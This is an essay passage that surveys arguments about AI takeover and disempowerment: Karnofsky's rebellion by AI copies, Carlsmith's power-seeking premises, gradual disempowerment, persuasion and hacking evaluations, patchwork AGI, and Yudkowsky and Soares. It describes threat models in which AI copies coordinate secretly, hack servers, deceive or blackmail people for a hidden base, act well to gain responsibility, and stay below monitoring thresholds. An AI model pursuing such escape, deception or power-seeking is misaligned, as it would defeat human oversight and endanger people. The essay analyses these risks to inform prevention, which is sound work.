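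Human conspiracies often fail because somebody talks. If each of 10,000 conspirators independently had a one in a thousand chance of giving the plan away, the chance of all of them keeping quiet would be about one in 22,000. Identical copies of an AI are not independent, so they might all keep the secret or all report it. Their similarity helps developers, who can learn a good deal about the rest by catching one copy plotting. It helps less if copies behave differently according to their instructions, or can tell when they are being watched.

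### Servers, allies and weapons

People could respond to an AI rebellion by switching off the computers, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a safe "headquarters" where they could run servers and build equipment. They could pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property for them. They could also exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake the records, so that copies of themselves seemed to be working for the company. If AIs already operated military drones, they might defend territory directly. From a headquarters, they could develop weapons, including biological ones, and recruit more allies. Karnofsky calls these examples speculative and doesn't rely on any one of them.

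A large population of AIs would be hard to keep secret, however. Epoch AI estimates that a million digital workers need about 70,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, these would draw nearly 50 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Human allies would have trouble hiding such a site, though they might pass it off as an ordinary data centre. Ten thousand workers would need only about 700 chips, which anyone with enough money can rent. The AIs would therefore have to carry out the early, secret part of the plan with a fairly small population.

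Karnofsky thinks that limiting the number of copies companies run would not remove the danger. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of unused computing power as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, one escaped AI could hack or rent some of that computing power, make a few copies of itself, earn money and expand.

Even after a successful rebellion, AIs would need electricity, spare parts and new chips. If they killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip factories, they would soon run out of all three. They might instead threaten people or take over governments, so this dependence on human workers is a stronger reason to doubt early human extinction than early human defeat.

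### Whether people would have equal help

The obvious objection to the argument from numbers is that if one company's copies rebelled, other companies and governments could use their own AIs to stop them. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power doesn't help if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against people. This assumes much more than a rebellion by one company's copies, because systems from competing developers would have to join the same side.

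Current figures support the reply as far as resources go. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rebellion confined to its systems would have only a minority of that power. Other developers' models are also not far behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of a leading model released four months earlier.

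Equal resources don't guarantee a successful defence, though. An attacker can choose one weak hospital network, while defenders have to protect them all. Developers also use similar data and training methods, so their AIs may have similar faults. If so, some of the defenders' systems could fail when the attackers' systems rebel. Karnofsky shows that AIs with only human-level ability aren't necessarily safe, but his conclusion depends on most of the world's AIs sharing a motive, and he gives no evidence for this in that essay.

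### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes a more complete argument, covering motives as well as ability, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument is about systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

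The first condition requires a system to outperform individual humans, but only at some tasks. A system could meet all three conditions while being worse than a good laboratory at science and worse than a child at folding laundry. Carlsmith expects such systems to seek power by default if their goals are even partly wrong, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Unlike the fallout from a nuclear accident, which is already hard to clean up, a planning system might try to spread.

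His argument that this leads to catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. The probabilities are those he originally gave, each assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build and afford such systems | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
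| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The figures are rough judgements, and the result is sensitive to each of them. Doubling the fifth, for example, doubles the result.

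Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or a single winner. He says he focuses less than some writers on recursive improvement or on one actor dominating the world, and he counts damage and loss of power across all systems together, so many unconnected systems could each take a little power. Copies and speed still matter because they affect whether people could correct early failures before the losses became permanent.

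Carlsmith also considers the objection that human power comes more from groups and technology than from individual brains. He agrees that the most powerful human actors have always been groups, but points out that AI systems could form groups too. A corporation with no people in it would not be limited by human abilities, or by the human values that corporations now follow to some extent. He thinks the comparison between people and chimpanzees is suggestive but weak, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

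### Losing influence without an attack

The arguments so far all involve AI that works against people, but Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a failure that doesn't require this. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, so companies and governments would increasingly pursue measurable substitutes for what they want. A police force might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. As more decisions passed to AI, people would find it harder to notice the difference or do anything about it. Christiano also describes a more violent ending, in which systems that have learned to seek influence all fail at once.

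Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave an economic version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies automate their management one after another because automated firms make decisions faster. These firms then prefer to deal with each other, since human partners are slow. Eventually they form a "production web" that can supply all its own needs and has no reason to preserve the air, water and farmland that people depend on. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any firm being cleverer than a well-run company today.

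Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why societies might not correct such a drift. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the system needs them. Someone can buy a cup of coffee partly because other people grow, ship and make it, and partly because she has earned money by working. In the United States, wages have been about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI did the work, by default most of this income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

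The same could happen to governments. A state that taxes its citizens' work needs them to be reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, but a state funded by taxes on AI companies would not. Those taxes could pay for an income that helps people live, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people dependent on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it even easier to replace people.

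In this account, AI could be dangerous even if it never sought power and did exactly what its owners asked, because owners who kept people in charge would be at a competitive disadvantage. Human-level ability would be enough if AI were cheaper than human workers, and it might only need to be good enough at most jobs.

There are reasons to doubt that the drift would be complete. Pensioners have a great deal of political influence although they no longer work, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers, and that Norway was a stable democracy before it was rich in oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters a lot because if AI stopped improving when it could do 80 per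 cent of jobs, employers would still need people for the rest, and those people could strike.

### Persuasion

AI might also gain influence by being exceptionally good at one thing, such as persuasion. The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in Britain gave their opinion on a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then gave their opinion again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

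The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than an ordinary chat on a non-political subject did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of practice with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than they would have after a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, whose company had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by about 7 pence.

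When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a person, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and people responded about equally to true and false claims.

In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like superhuman speed than superhuman quality. Six debaters typing at once might match the AI's output if they avoided repeating each other, but nobody has tested this. The result still matters because a company could provide an AI debater for every voter, while no campaign could provide six human ones.

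Persuading people in these experiments is far from controlling a country. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to spend a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which most people would not do with a stranger's chatbot. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might be easier to influence, but these experiments didn't measure that.

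### Hacking

Hacking is more directly useful for gaining power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at the same 80 per cent success rate as METR's stricter version. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, this horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage 16-minute tasks. Claude Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

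AISI also has two simulated company networks. The easier one requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the easier one in six of ten attempts and the harder one in three of ten. The networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-protected company.

Later models have gone further. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classified the model at that level. The security company Irregular tested Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

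None of these tests shows that AI is better than the best human hackers. A single expert can finish each of AISI's tasks in a day or two, and a government's hacking team could do all of them. AI changes how many people can have such a team. An attacker running thousands of copies of an AI could try to break into every poorly defended organisation in a country, so skills that are common among experts could cause extraordinary damage.

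### General ability from limited agents

Persuasion and hacking are separate skills, but a network of agents could combine them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-level general ability might first appear this way, in a group of agents that can together do what people can do, though no single agent can. The paper calls this *patchwork AGI*. Its example is a financial report produced by dividing the work among agents with different tools.

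They expect economic incentives to encourage this. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Common communication standards let agents find and hire each other. The network might also hire people for physical work or rare expertise, while agents keep control of the goals. Its ability could grow slowly as specialists join, or jump when somebody releases a better coordinator.

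Financial analysis is a favourable example, because coordination helped most with that task in the controlled experiments. On other tasks it made no difference or made results worse, and the agents on MoltBook barely cooperated. A better coordinator might improve these results.

Rules that rely on testing one model at a time could easily miss a patchwork AGI. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A thousand specialised models, each trained with slightly less, would fall below that threshold. Even if every developer tested its own model honestly, none would be responsible for what the thousand could do together. Testing every combination in advance would be impractical, since a thousand models can form about 41 billion teams of four.

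A regulator could require developers to test their models with other agents and common tools, which would catch some dangerous combinations. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest monitoring networks of agents by recording the hardest tasks that groups complete and looking for clusters that keep working together and exchange unusually large amounts of information. Some of the measures should stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below the thresholds.

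Tomašev and colleagues propose remedies that resemble financial regulation. Agents would operate in a partly closed market, with an identity tied to a legal owner, a deposit they would lose for harmful behaviour, and automatic halts when activity rose too fast. They think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can monitor messages between agents more easily than reasoning inside one system. That advantage depends on the agents using the market. A company that ran the whole network privately could withhold the messages from regulators, and agents might communicate through unmonitored channels instead.

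### Minds far beyond ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the decisive danger comes at a much higher level of ability. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning.

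Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how AI is trained. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into code, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that the resulting goals would include human survival. In their view, a mind with other goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and would be far better than people at getting its way. They can't say how it would defeat humanity but are confident that it would, just as a beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can predict that it will win.

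On this view, experience with weaker systems provides little protection. Developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, and then have to rely on them with AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct them and try again.

A defender of the argument from numbers could say that Yudkowsky and Soares place the start of the danger too late. In their book's story, the AI at first relies on secret copies and human helpers, and becomes vastly more intelligent only later. The danger could therefore begin with human-level copies, even for people who think that the quality of intelligence decides the outcome.

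Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence is harder to accept. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, whereas a plan against humanity would depend on experiments, factories and accidents. A brilliant mind would still have to find out whether its new weapon worked. They would answer that a much better mind needs fewer experiments and would choose a plan with fewer things to go wrong. Nobody has any experience of such a mind, so the disagreement is mostly about how much better than the best human groups a mind could plan.

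### Power instead of intelligence

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the discussion pays too much attention to intelligence. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world. People are powerful because of their tools and institutions, they argue, and AI is one more tool. A stupid system in charge of missiles is more dangerous than a highly intelligent one that can only draft letters.

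People can therefore limit the danger by limiting what AI may do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that engineers already use, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in ways to stop it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations take time to change and businesses in sensitive fields have to show that new systems are safe. They also argue that an AI literal-minded enough to destroy the world to make paper clips would fail at simple errands long before anyone let it run a factory.

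Carlsmith's third premise challenges this last point. A system that understood its situation could do its errands perfectly in order to gain more responsibility. Kulveit and colleagues would add that companies may remove the limits if competitors are making money without them. Technical limits can also fail, as they did with OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have begun to test this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI clearly beat trained individuals at persuasion, which counts somewhat against the prediction. The finding doesn't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy is not against one's interests, giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly is, and the human persuaders worked alone.

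### Warning time, actors and remedies

These views lead to different preparations. The table compares what each implies if it is right.

| Source of danger | Warning time | Who is involved | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge numbers of human-level copies | Possibly years while numbers grow, then little | One developer's AIs, or most of the world's | Control of computing power, secure servers, monitoring of messages |
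| Systems that seek power | Some, if early failures are visible | One system or many | Better training, tests for hidden goals, caution about deployment |
| Gradual loss of influence | Years or decades, with no clear alarm | Nearly all companies and states | Taxes on AI income, stronger democratic institutions, international agreements |
| Expert skill at hacking or persuasion | Months | Anyone with access | Better software security, limits on access |
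| Patchwork AGI | Little, unless somebody monitors the networks | Many developers and users | Market rules, monitoring, liability for groups of agents |
| A mind far beyond ours | Perhaps none that people would recognise | A single developer is enough | An international halt |
| Too much power in unreliable systems | Decades, as AI spreads | Many organisations | Restricted access, human control, resilience |

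The estimate of months for hacking comes from the gap between leading models and those anyone can download. That gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and is now four or five, according to The Decoder. At AISI's doubling rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks a little over half as long as those a leading model can. So defenders have a few months to use a new model before attackers can download something comparable. AISI warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

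Several of the remedies conflict. Open models help maintain the balance of power that Karnofsky's critics rely on, but they also enable more people to attack a hospital. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. This would also help address Karnofsky's scenario, because it would limit how many copies of an AI could run. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few approved developers, because doing so concentrates power and makes a single failure more damaging.

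Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for a treaty of this kind, because AI that already exists might be enough to start it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen after developers release their systems, when employers decide whom to replace and governments decide whom to tax. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Limits on AI would cost money, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind others.
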